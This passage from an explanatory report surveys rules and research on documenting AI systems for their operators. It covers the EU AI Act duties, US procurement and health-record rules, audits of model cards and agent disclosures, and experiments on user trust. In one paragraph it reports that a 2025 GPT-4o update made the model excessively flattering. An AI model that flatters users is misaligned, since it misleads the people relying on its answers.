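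The list would have helped with several of the earlier problems. For instance, a provider that knew its translator could not read Nepali in Latin letters would have to state this in the input requirements. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems. In emergency services, the Act classes systems as high-risk if they classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatch. A tool that only translates messages arguably does neither.

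Article 13 also doesn't specify which accuracy measure a provider must state. A provider could state only overall accuracy, which didn't show the false alarms in the weld example. Technical standards could also require sensitivity and specificity, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed these duties.

### What the operator must report back

Article 26 requires operators to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If operators control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months.

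Operators have to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and what they must do next depends on what they find:

- For ordinary findings, they inform the provider "where relevant". The provider must have a monitoring plan for collecting and analysing such information.
- If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using it.
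- After a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of legal protections for fundamental rights, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Most cases a developer could learn from fall into the first group. A recruiter who notices that the system undervalues foreign diplomas may correct the ranking by hand each time, without seeing it as a matter for the provider. Vague instructions also lead to vague monitoring, because the monitoring is done "on the basis of the instructions". The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for providers' monitoring plans, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

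### Dates, and the duty to train staff

The Omnibus postponed the duties under Articles 13, 25 and 26, which were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Information for firms that build on a general-purpose model (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for those already on sale |
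| Articles 13, 25 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

For now, a firm that builds a recruitment system can demand documentation from the model's developer, but it has no duty under Article 13 to pass anything on to the personnel department. The delay may last longer for existing products, because a provider that puts the first unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Buyers in 2028 may therefore find that one recruitment system comes with full instructions for use while a competing one legally comes with none.

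The list of required information could also become shorter for medical devices. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit certain requirements, including those in Article 13, where existing product law gives at least equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

The AI literacy duty survived in a weaker form. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage literacy. The final text keeps the duty on firms, but they now have to "support the development" of literacy and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still take account of each person's training and the setting in which the system is used, so one general video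 for all staff would be hard to defend. But a firm can now argue that holding a course was enough, whatever staff learned from it, whereas the old wording gave authorities a result to check.

### What US agencies must obtain

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 13, but the federal government sets conditions for its own purchases. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) requires agencies that buy a large language model to obtain at least an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources, such as tutorials, that help staff use the product; and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including bias test results and details of any changes a reseller has made to the model.

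The memorandum carries out an order by President Trump that federal agencies should buy only truthful and ideologically neutral models, which affects what the documents are for. A developer that already publishes a system card can probably use it to satisfy that part of the minimum, but an agency that wants to summarise benefit claims may still receive no results for that task. The feedback channel may be more useful, because the agency can require it in the contract and staff can report problems that no system card covers.

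### The health records rule and its repeal

Electronic health record software needs federal certification before hospitals can use it in some Medicare programmes. The first Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability rule, HTI-1 (2024), set conditions for certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as one that warns of sepsis. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the rule's definition of these tools covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Developers did not have to offer such tools, but those that did had to give users enough information to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

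The HTI-1 rule required developers to disclose 31 "source attributes" of a tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and the plans for monitoring and maintaining it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses and gives the deadline as 31 December 2024. Users had to be able to reach the information in plain language from within the software. Some institutions made the source attributes part of their buying process. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to a guide on clinical AI, refers to a checklist for new tools that requires them.

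In December 2025, ONC, the responsible office within the Department of Health and Human Services, proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were.

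ONC nevertheless published the HTI-5 final rule on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December. It scaled back much of the rest of its proposal, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34. But Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule removes every source-attribute requirement, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), though it is unclear whether that would bring new transparency requirements.

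Vendors can still supply the information, so the repeal is a natural test of Grossman and Milgrom's argument about silence. Hospitals know that vendors have the answers for tools already on sale, because HTI-1 required them, and can reasonably treat a refusal to share them as a bad sign. With a new tool, hospitals can't be sure that any answers exist. If the argument is right, vendors should keep documenting their older tools but disclose less about new ones.

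### When the model changes

Each of these documents describes a particular version of a model. Developers often sell access to a model under both a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and a general name, which switches to the newest version when the developer releases it. If an operator uses the general name, its model can change without the operator doing anything. If it uses the dated name, it keeps the same model until the developer retires that version, after which the operator's requests fail.

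Operators mostly learn of such changes through emails, release notes and lists of retirement dates. Anthropic's published policy promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Whether that is enough time to test a replacement depends on whether the operator has kept its earlier test data. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to find radiology reports that mention an urgent finding, and 2% of its reports do. To test a replacement on 100 urgent reports, staff would have to mark the right answers on about 5,000 reports. At 100 per working day, that takes ten weeks, longer than the 60 days. A hospital that saved the marked reports from its first validation could run the new test in a day.

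Smaller changes may come with no notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI (2025) admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and promised to announce even subtle updates in future. The episode suggests that a rule requiring notice of "significant" changes would not have helped, because OpenAI misjudged how significant the update was.

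Under the EU AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe changes that the provider planned at the outset. A provider that finds its system in breach of the Act must correct or withdraw it and inform the operators affected. Developers of general-purpose models must keep their documentation up to date. But the Act sets no minimum notice for retiring a model, so a firm that builds on one has to secure a notice period in its contract.

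### Paperwork or evidence

The main objection to all these duties is that they produce documents nobody uses. ONC justified the repeal partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. It also argued that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. The EU also cited a heavier burden than expected when it postponed its own duties, but it attributed that burden largely to late standards. Research only partly supports the case for documentation. Winecoff and Bogen found mixed evidence for each way it might improve governance, such as informing users or making developers think about risks.

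Nonalgorithmic replies that the cards' main readers were always the hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams, not the clinician on a night shift. Those teams could ask for evidence before a tool went live and later compare its performance with what the vendor had promised. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so that review cannot replace the cards for them. The objection and the reply can both be right because they concern different readers. Low use at the bedside is a good reason to take a card off the clinician's screen, but it does little to justify dropping the requirement that vendors write one.

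The essay also cites a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. These figures are public because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced their release. The case is better evidence for monitoring than for model cards, since the figures came from checks made while the system was in use. They don't show how often the AI was wrong, because a system that passes doubtful requests to a clinician may be working as intended.

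The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective considers its instructions, among other things. The court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A patient whose bleed went undetected could use the instructions for the head-scan tool as evidence. A rejected job applicant would probably have to rely on discrimination law instead, because the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data.

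The record can also count against the operator. If the instructions warn that the tool misses small bleeds in elderly patients, a hospital that ignored the warning will find it hard to blame the developer. This gives developers a reason to list every limit they can think of, which is the excessive disclosure that Grossman feared. Whether a document can support a legal claim depends on how specific it is. A court would struggle to find "high accuracy across diverse populations" false, but it could test a statement that the tool flagged 90% of bleeds at a given threshold in 2,000 scans.

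Hospitals in the United States can still obtain such statements by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and to require them again with every model update. That would give a hospital a claim for breach of contract, which certification alone did not. But each hospital now has to negotiate for information they all used to receive. Legal 500 notes that commenters on HTI-5 warned that vendors might sell the removed features as premium extras.

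## Audits and surveys of the documents

Researchers have checked thousands of these documents to count how often developers leave each heading blank. They have surveyed far fewer people about how they write and read the documents. The counts show what an operator could learn from a document, but the operator may know less than that.

### Model cards in 2022

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program then searched each card for keywords that indicate a particular section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

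| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The training sections most often covered settings such as batch size, which help another developer reproduce the model but are of little use to an operator.

Liang and colleagues also used software to sort the sentences by topic. About 30% of the limitations sections discussed limits of the data, and 27% discussed limits of the model. So only 5% to 10% of all cards described either kind of limit, depending on how many described both, though the software may have missed some. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but an operator still doesn't know which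 inputs cause mistakes.

Keywords can show that a card mentions a subject, but not that the information is correct. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so many of the cards probably come from people with no customers to inform. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what a hospital's vendor would supply.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for these models. The cards averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. They then compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

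Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads rose by 29% in the batch of 16 models (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and affected the comparison models too, so it explains little. Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people understood a model's limits, since the card may have attracted them by making the model easier to install.

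*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on how fully they covered 11 subjects, and found more cards that mention limits than the earlier study did. Roughly 60% listed out-of-scope uses. Many mentioned limitations but few described them in depth, whereas cards usually gave details of architecture, computing needs and test metrics. The two studies selected and coded cards too differently to establish a trend.

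### What large developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model. Seven companies submitted their own answers, and the researchers compiled public information about the other six. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the answers. Newer models have since replaced OpenAI's o3 and many of the others in the study.

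The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall reflects a harder test, because 55 of the questions were new and some of the old ones had become stricter. For example, a company could no longer earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation".

Some companies became less open. In 2024, Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025, it said it did not publicly disclose how it handles versions of its newer Nova models, though its cloud platform shows each model's life-cycle stage. An operator planning to repeat its local validation would have found the earlier answer more useful.

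These are the average scores on the subjects that matter most to operators:

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Protections and guidance for firms that build on the model | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Release, including terms of use and change logs | 69% |
| Monitoring after release, including incident reports and feedback | 43% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Risks, including limitations | 32% |
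| Impact, including who uses the model | 29% |
| Usage data | 25% |

Companies disclosed more about what customers may do with a model than about where it fails. The percentages allow only a rough comparison, because some questions were much easier to answer than others. For example, every company earned the points for its terms of use, which it would have to write anyway.

Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model may do well on questions it has already seen, so without this figure an operator cannot tell how far a high score will carry over to its own cases.

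The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. This fits Grossman's view that buyers can ask for information when they know what they need to find out. But the evidence is weak because there were only four such companies, and the fourth, Amazon, scored 39. All four submitted their own answers, compared with two of the seven companies that sell to both businesses and consumers. Companies that submitted answers scored about twice as high on average as those that did not, partly because they could include previously unpublished information.

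### What vendors disclose about agents

An operator may buy an agent, a system that uses tools such as a browser or a customer database to carry out tasks with little supervision. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They used public sources and did not test the agents. At least one other researcher checked each entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

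The 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers 30 agents, found no information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety (56%), compared with about 8% of its other entries. For 25 of the agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Nine agents came with capability scores.

Only four of the agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Operators of the others may be able to read a card for the underlying model, but that card may not cover what happens when the model can take actions such as deleting customer records.

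The safety entries were blank most often for agents sold to businesses (66%), although companies that supply businesses did best in Wan and colleagues' study. One explanation is that these vendors publish what their customers usually ask for, which is certificates of data security and legal compliance. HubSpot, for example, publishes such certificates. It also says that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, its system for building agents from templates, but does not give the method or results. Even a fuller account would have gaps, because HubSpot cannot foresee everything its customers will build.

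Vendors may also give paying customers unpublished documents, so Staufer and colleagues' count better reflects what a buyer can find out before contacting a vendor than what existing customers know.

Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, separate what developers describe from what they have shown to work. They had language models assess 30 public agent projects on 40 features, such as a limit on how long the agent can run. Levels ranged from zero to seven, but any level above two required evidence from actual runs. The models had only code and documentation, so no project could go above two. Seventeen projects reached level one and one reached level two. For the other 12, the models had not seen the files they needed.

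When the assessors judged the same files again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same. When they received a different selection of files, only 11 of 22 stayed the same. An audit's results can therefore depend heavily on which files the auditor opens. Naik and colleagues, who work for an AI company, have not yet validated the levels. They say their findings describe the method rather than the quality of the projects.

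### Why documents go unread

Some sections may be blank because they are hard to write, not because developers want to hide something. Liang and colleagues cite a Hugging Face study in which users found the sections on limitations and intended uses the hardest to write. *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems* (Piorkowski, González and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at IBM helped teams document their models. The teams struggled to produce descriptions, and it was hard to judge whether readers would find them good.

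Piorkowski and colleagues asked 35 people who build models to rate sections of six FactSheets, IBM's version of a model card. The raters judged nine qualities, including completeness, supporting evidence and suitable vocabulary. In a second study, 19 model builders had 20 minutes to write one section about a model of their own. Some first saw examples or answered questions about what the reader would need.

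All 19 writers in the study wrote for an imaginary reader, Carmen, who had a technical background and six months' experience in data science. She was meant to keep them from assuming too much knowledge, but a nurse or recruiter would know far less about models than she did. The people who judged the documents were also data scientists. The study can therefore show whether model builders find a document clear, but not whether operators do.

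Writing for the wrong audience is one of four likely reasons why operators leave documents unread, and length is another. The FactSheets were 5 to 13 printed pages long, which Piorkowski and colleagues considered too long for their experiment, so each rater read only three to five sections. The average Hugging Face card had only 191 words, so its main problem was probably missing information.

Documents also go out of date. Earlier research on ordinary software, which Piorkowski and colleagues cite, found that users disliked documentation because it was often incomplete, hard to read and outdated. Programmers dislike writing it, and the job often falls to technical writers who don't know every detail of the product. With AI models, customers may not be able to tell whether a document is current. Six of the companies in Wan and colleagues' study did not disclose how they number and retire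 versions, which makes it harder to match a document to the model in use.

Finally, a document may not help with any decision the reader has to make. A purchasing officer has to choose between two products, and a radiologist has to decide whether to trust one alert. A document organised around training data and test metrics does not directly help with either decision. This may be why, as ONC argued, clinicians rarely opened model cards while treating patients.

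Winecoff and Bogen found related problems inside organisations. Staff had too little time or reward for documentation, teams communicated poorly, people who noticed an ethical problem could not always act on it, and the documents did not fit into daily work. Only eight of the 37 proposals they reviewed included any evidence from use, and they found the other 14 empirical studies separately. They selected publications for relevance, not systematically, and one of them did the initial coding. Their review shows that these obstacles occur, but not how common they are or which is the main reason operators don't read the documents.

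### From a completed field to an informed operator

An audit typically gives credit when a field contains suitable information. The operator learns from that information only if it is also true and applies to the version in use, and if someone who can act on it reads and understands it.

Software can fill in a section of a model card without anyone at the developer thinking about the subject. Of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 appeared to come from software that builds models and fills in part of the card. Automatic figures may well be more accurate than a person's estimates. But if similar software filled in the limitations section with standard text, the share of completed sections would rise without operators learning anything new.

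Wan and colleagues gave companies a point for saying that they lacked a piece of information and naming who had it. This is fair to candid companies, but it also means that a company can score highly without having the information. IBM and Writer scored 80% and 100% on usage data, yet both said that they lacked information from customers about how much those customers use the models and for what.

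Buyers can also learn from refusals. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by stating that the information was proprietary. Unlike a blank, this response gives a buyer reason to think that an answer exists, and the buyer can ask for it under a confidentiality agreement.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outside assessors interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the system's users, and inspect data, models and test results. They tried this on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and also consulted six experts. They report early evidence that the method finds problems specific to each system. But they assume that a better process leads to better results, and say that showing that it does would take long-term research across several fields.

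None of these studies links the quality of a document to errors in operation. A fairer test of that link would vary the document but keep the system the same, because a developer that writes careful documents probably also tests its systems more carefully. For example, a vendor whose head-scan tool runs in 40 hospitals could give 20 of them, chosen at random, a better account of the tool's limits, and then compare how many of its mistakes staff catch in the two groups.

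## Experiments on what people think an AI can do and how to correct it

A document can describe a limit clearly without changing what its readers do. Researchers test whether information affects people's decisions by giving them different messages about the same system and comparing what they decide. Most of these experiments last less than an hour, and the participants are members of the public recruited through websites that pay for small online tasks. Many used language models from before 2025, so their accuracy figures are out of date, though the way people judge AI systems probably changes more slowly than the systems do.

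### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try a general-purpose model on every task, so people try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these guesses. Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. The participant then saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly, and could revise the estimate. Participants did this 15 times in about 12 minutes, and the survey produced 18,972 judgements. The questions came from 79 sets that researchers use to test models, on subjects from law to reasoning puzzles.

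When the pairs of questions were chosen at random, most people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed participants more of those. The model's predictions suggest that people generalise in a consistent way. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry changes what they expect on a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom does not change what they expect in arithmetic. The average predicted chance that someone would revise an estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

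This habit works well for judging people, since someone who can do college physics can usually do school arithmetic. It fails when a model's abilities don't follow the human order of difficulty. Llama 2, a 2023 model, answered an economics question about saving correctly but got a basic sum wrong. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one problem but not in a nearly identical one.

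As a result, a better model can do worse in use. The share of correct answers that a user gets from model f is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x),

where h(x | f) is the share of the user's requests that are of type x, given what the user believes about the model, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers that type correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. People soon learn to give A only arithmetic, and all its answers are right. People who see B solve advanced problems give it all three kinds, and if these are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong. B can do everything that A can, and more. Whether its users are worse off depends on what a wrong answer costs them.

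Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models of the time with what people would expect of them. When a wrong answer counted as much as a missed opportunity, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When users needed to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, but the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored only 0.392. At that setting, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions that the model got wrong. People therefore gave both models, on average, a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions they got wrong. The ranking rests on a very small difference, and on beliefs that a program predicted rather than beliefs that GPT-4's users reported. The excessive optimism about both models is the more important result, though it comes from people who had seen only one earlier answer.

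### Confident wording and long explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 301 participants in the United States on how well users can judge an answer by its wording. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Researchers treat the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence, but users normally see only the text.

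GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now out of date. The questions were chosen to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Each participant read 40 answers, with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

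One measure was how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities reached 75% to 78%, while participants' estimates reached only 59% or 60%. Another measure was calibration error, the average gap between the estimates and the share of answers that were correct. If a participant gave 20 answers a 90% chance and 12 of them were right, the gap for those answers would be 30 percentage points. Participants had much larger calibration errors than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models.

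A second experiment varied the certainty and length of the explanations. They opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and were long, short or limited to that opening statement. Participants gave lower estimates when the wording was less certain and higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

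However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' own answers. Participants in the multiple-choice groups chose their answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and scored slightly below it (51% against 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% for PaLM 2). When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one. Similarly, a warning that a translation may be wrong is of little use to a 911 dispatcher unless they can bring in an interpreter.

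The remedy also requires the model's confidence to be reliable. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) tested newer commercial models in a preregistered study, one whose plan was made public before data collection. The models' confidence still exceeded their accuracy on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, although reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates. An operator that displays confidence scores should therefore check them on its own difficult cases, where users most need a warning.

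### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They studied about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features hidden. In most rounds, either an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

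Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, experience with AI and exposure to news about it into an index of AI background. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of switching after an AI suggestion. The chance peaked at 25% for those with some background and fell to 16% at the top. This fits their theory that people with no knowledge of a technology distrust it, people with a little knowledge are overconfident about it, and people with a lot know when to question it.

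The result supports that theory less strongly than the curve suggests. Switching to a right answer counted the same as switching to a wrong one, so more switching need not mean worse judgement. The differences are also small, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so there were few real experts at the top. The experiment also did not assign people their level of knowledge, so something else about those with a little knowledge may explain why they switched more. An introductory course on AI could make staff more willing to follow a system without making them better at spotting its mistakes, but this experiment did not test a course.

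### Telling people how accurate a system is

The simplest correction is to state the system's accuracy. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment on detecting deceptive texts in which people trusted the machine less when the stated accuracy was lower. But even a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss if half the texts are deceptive, made them trust its predictions more than no figure did. Participants may have taken the figure as a sign that someone had tested the machine.

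When the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency ("so many right out of so many"), a stated accuracy of 50% had almost the same effect as no figure. Adding such an explanation is an easy improvement for anyone who writes instructions for use. Higher trust went with more accurate decisions in this experiment, which suggests that participants had relied on the machine too little to begin with.

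Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), neither guidelines nor an accuracy statement significantly raised people's trust in the machine, though a small effect may have gone undetected. Participants said the tutorial was useful, but they could not understand why certain words pointed to deception. The aircraft experiment described the AI either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The stronger description raised the switching rate by only about 1.7 percentage points.

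People responded more to how well a system performed. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right about 3%, 76% or 97% of the time, with explanations that varied in how faithfully they reflected how the classifiers worked. Trust followed accuracy, and no classifier was trusted more than a more accurate one, whatever explanations they gave. With the most accurate classifier, self-reported trust averaged 2.7 whether its explanations were faithful or not. People can respond to accuracy this way only if they can recognise mistakes, which a dispatcher who doesn't read Nepali cannot do.

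None of these messages helps a user identify which answers to doubt, so they do little for what Lee and See call resolution. At best, they can improve calibration by bringing the user's general level of trust closer to the system's actual reliability.

### Learning where a system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, built a game to study how people learn which of an AI's answers to doubt. Players sorted objects on an assembly line into defective and sound ones with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's advice or choose "compute", which gave a perfect answer at a price that left them with no gain. They earned 4 cents for accepting good advice and lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice.

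Marvin was right 80% of the time, so players who always accepted its advice would earn an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. To make money, they had to learn where it failed. Its mistakes followed a simple rule, such as failing on every blue square, and players saw the result after each decision. A player who had learned the rule could accept the good advice and compute the rest, for an average of 3.2 cents per object.

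Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. Suppose the old version failed on blue squares, a fifth of the objects, and a player keeps computing those and accepting Marvin's advice on the rest. If the new version's mistakes are all among the blue squares, she still earns 3.2 cents per object. If they are all among the other objects, she accepts good advice on 65% of objects and bad advice on 15%, and earns only 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object, even though the new version is more accurate.

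The players' results were less extreme but went in the same direction. Players whose new version made new kinds of mistake did worse than those who received no update, while players whose new version only removed old mistakes did better. Performance levelled off again as players learned the new pattern.

Bansal and colleagues suggest measuring an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every model became more accurate, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest figure was for a model that predicted deaths in hospital, whose new version failed on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic change, so most commercial updates may introduce fewer such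 errors.

A developer can reduce the problem by changing what it trains the model to minimise. The usual measure of error, L, gives the same weight to old and new mistakes. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new ones:

L + λD,

where D measures error only on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much these count. At first, raising λ made updates more compatible at little cost in accuracy, but high compatibility could cost more.

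The game differs greatly from real work. Its right answers were random, so nobody could become an expert at the task, and real systems seldom fail according to such a simple rule. But updates can cause the same problem even without a simple rule. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor has learned to trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces mistakes on those patients. A release note that reports only the higher accuracy would leave the doctor worse informed than before. It should also list the kinds of case that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not.

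### Describing failures in advance

The players learned from mistakes that cost them money. A developer that already knows where its system fails could tell users instead. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such messages, which they call behaviour descriptions, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. One such description might state that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time.

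The researchers recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and divided them among three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had help from an AI, and 25 had the same help plus descriptions of the AI's performance. Everyone with an AI learned that it was 90% accurate. Participants then labelled 30 items, including 10 from two types that the AI handled much worse. Whenever one of these 10 came up, the people given descriptions saw the AI's accuracy for that type of item.

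Cabrera and colleagues found that the descriptions could significantly improve accuracy. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on items with a description and relied on the AI more for items without one. The second effect should reassure a vendor that fears losing sales by admitting specific failures. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much participants said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the benefit.

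The benefit was not universal and depended on how obvious the AI's mistakes already were and whether people could supply the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites figures that show how much the tasks differed, though they do not isolate the effect of the descriptions.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
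|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI scored 73% here rather than 90% because a third of the items came from its weak groups. If it got 18 of the 20 ordinary items right, it got only about 4 of the other 10. People knew enough about birds to catch many of the AI's mistakes, but with reviews they did little better than guessing between two answers, and they lowered the AI's score by overruling it.

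Cabrera and colleagues recommend descriptions that suggest what the user should do, are short enough to remember, and cover only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore constant warnings. A cautious legal department might produce a long list of limits, which would meet none of these conditions. Developers can't always repair the failures they know about, because new training data can be expensive and repairing one failure sometimes causes another.

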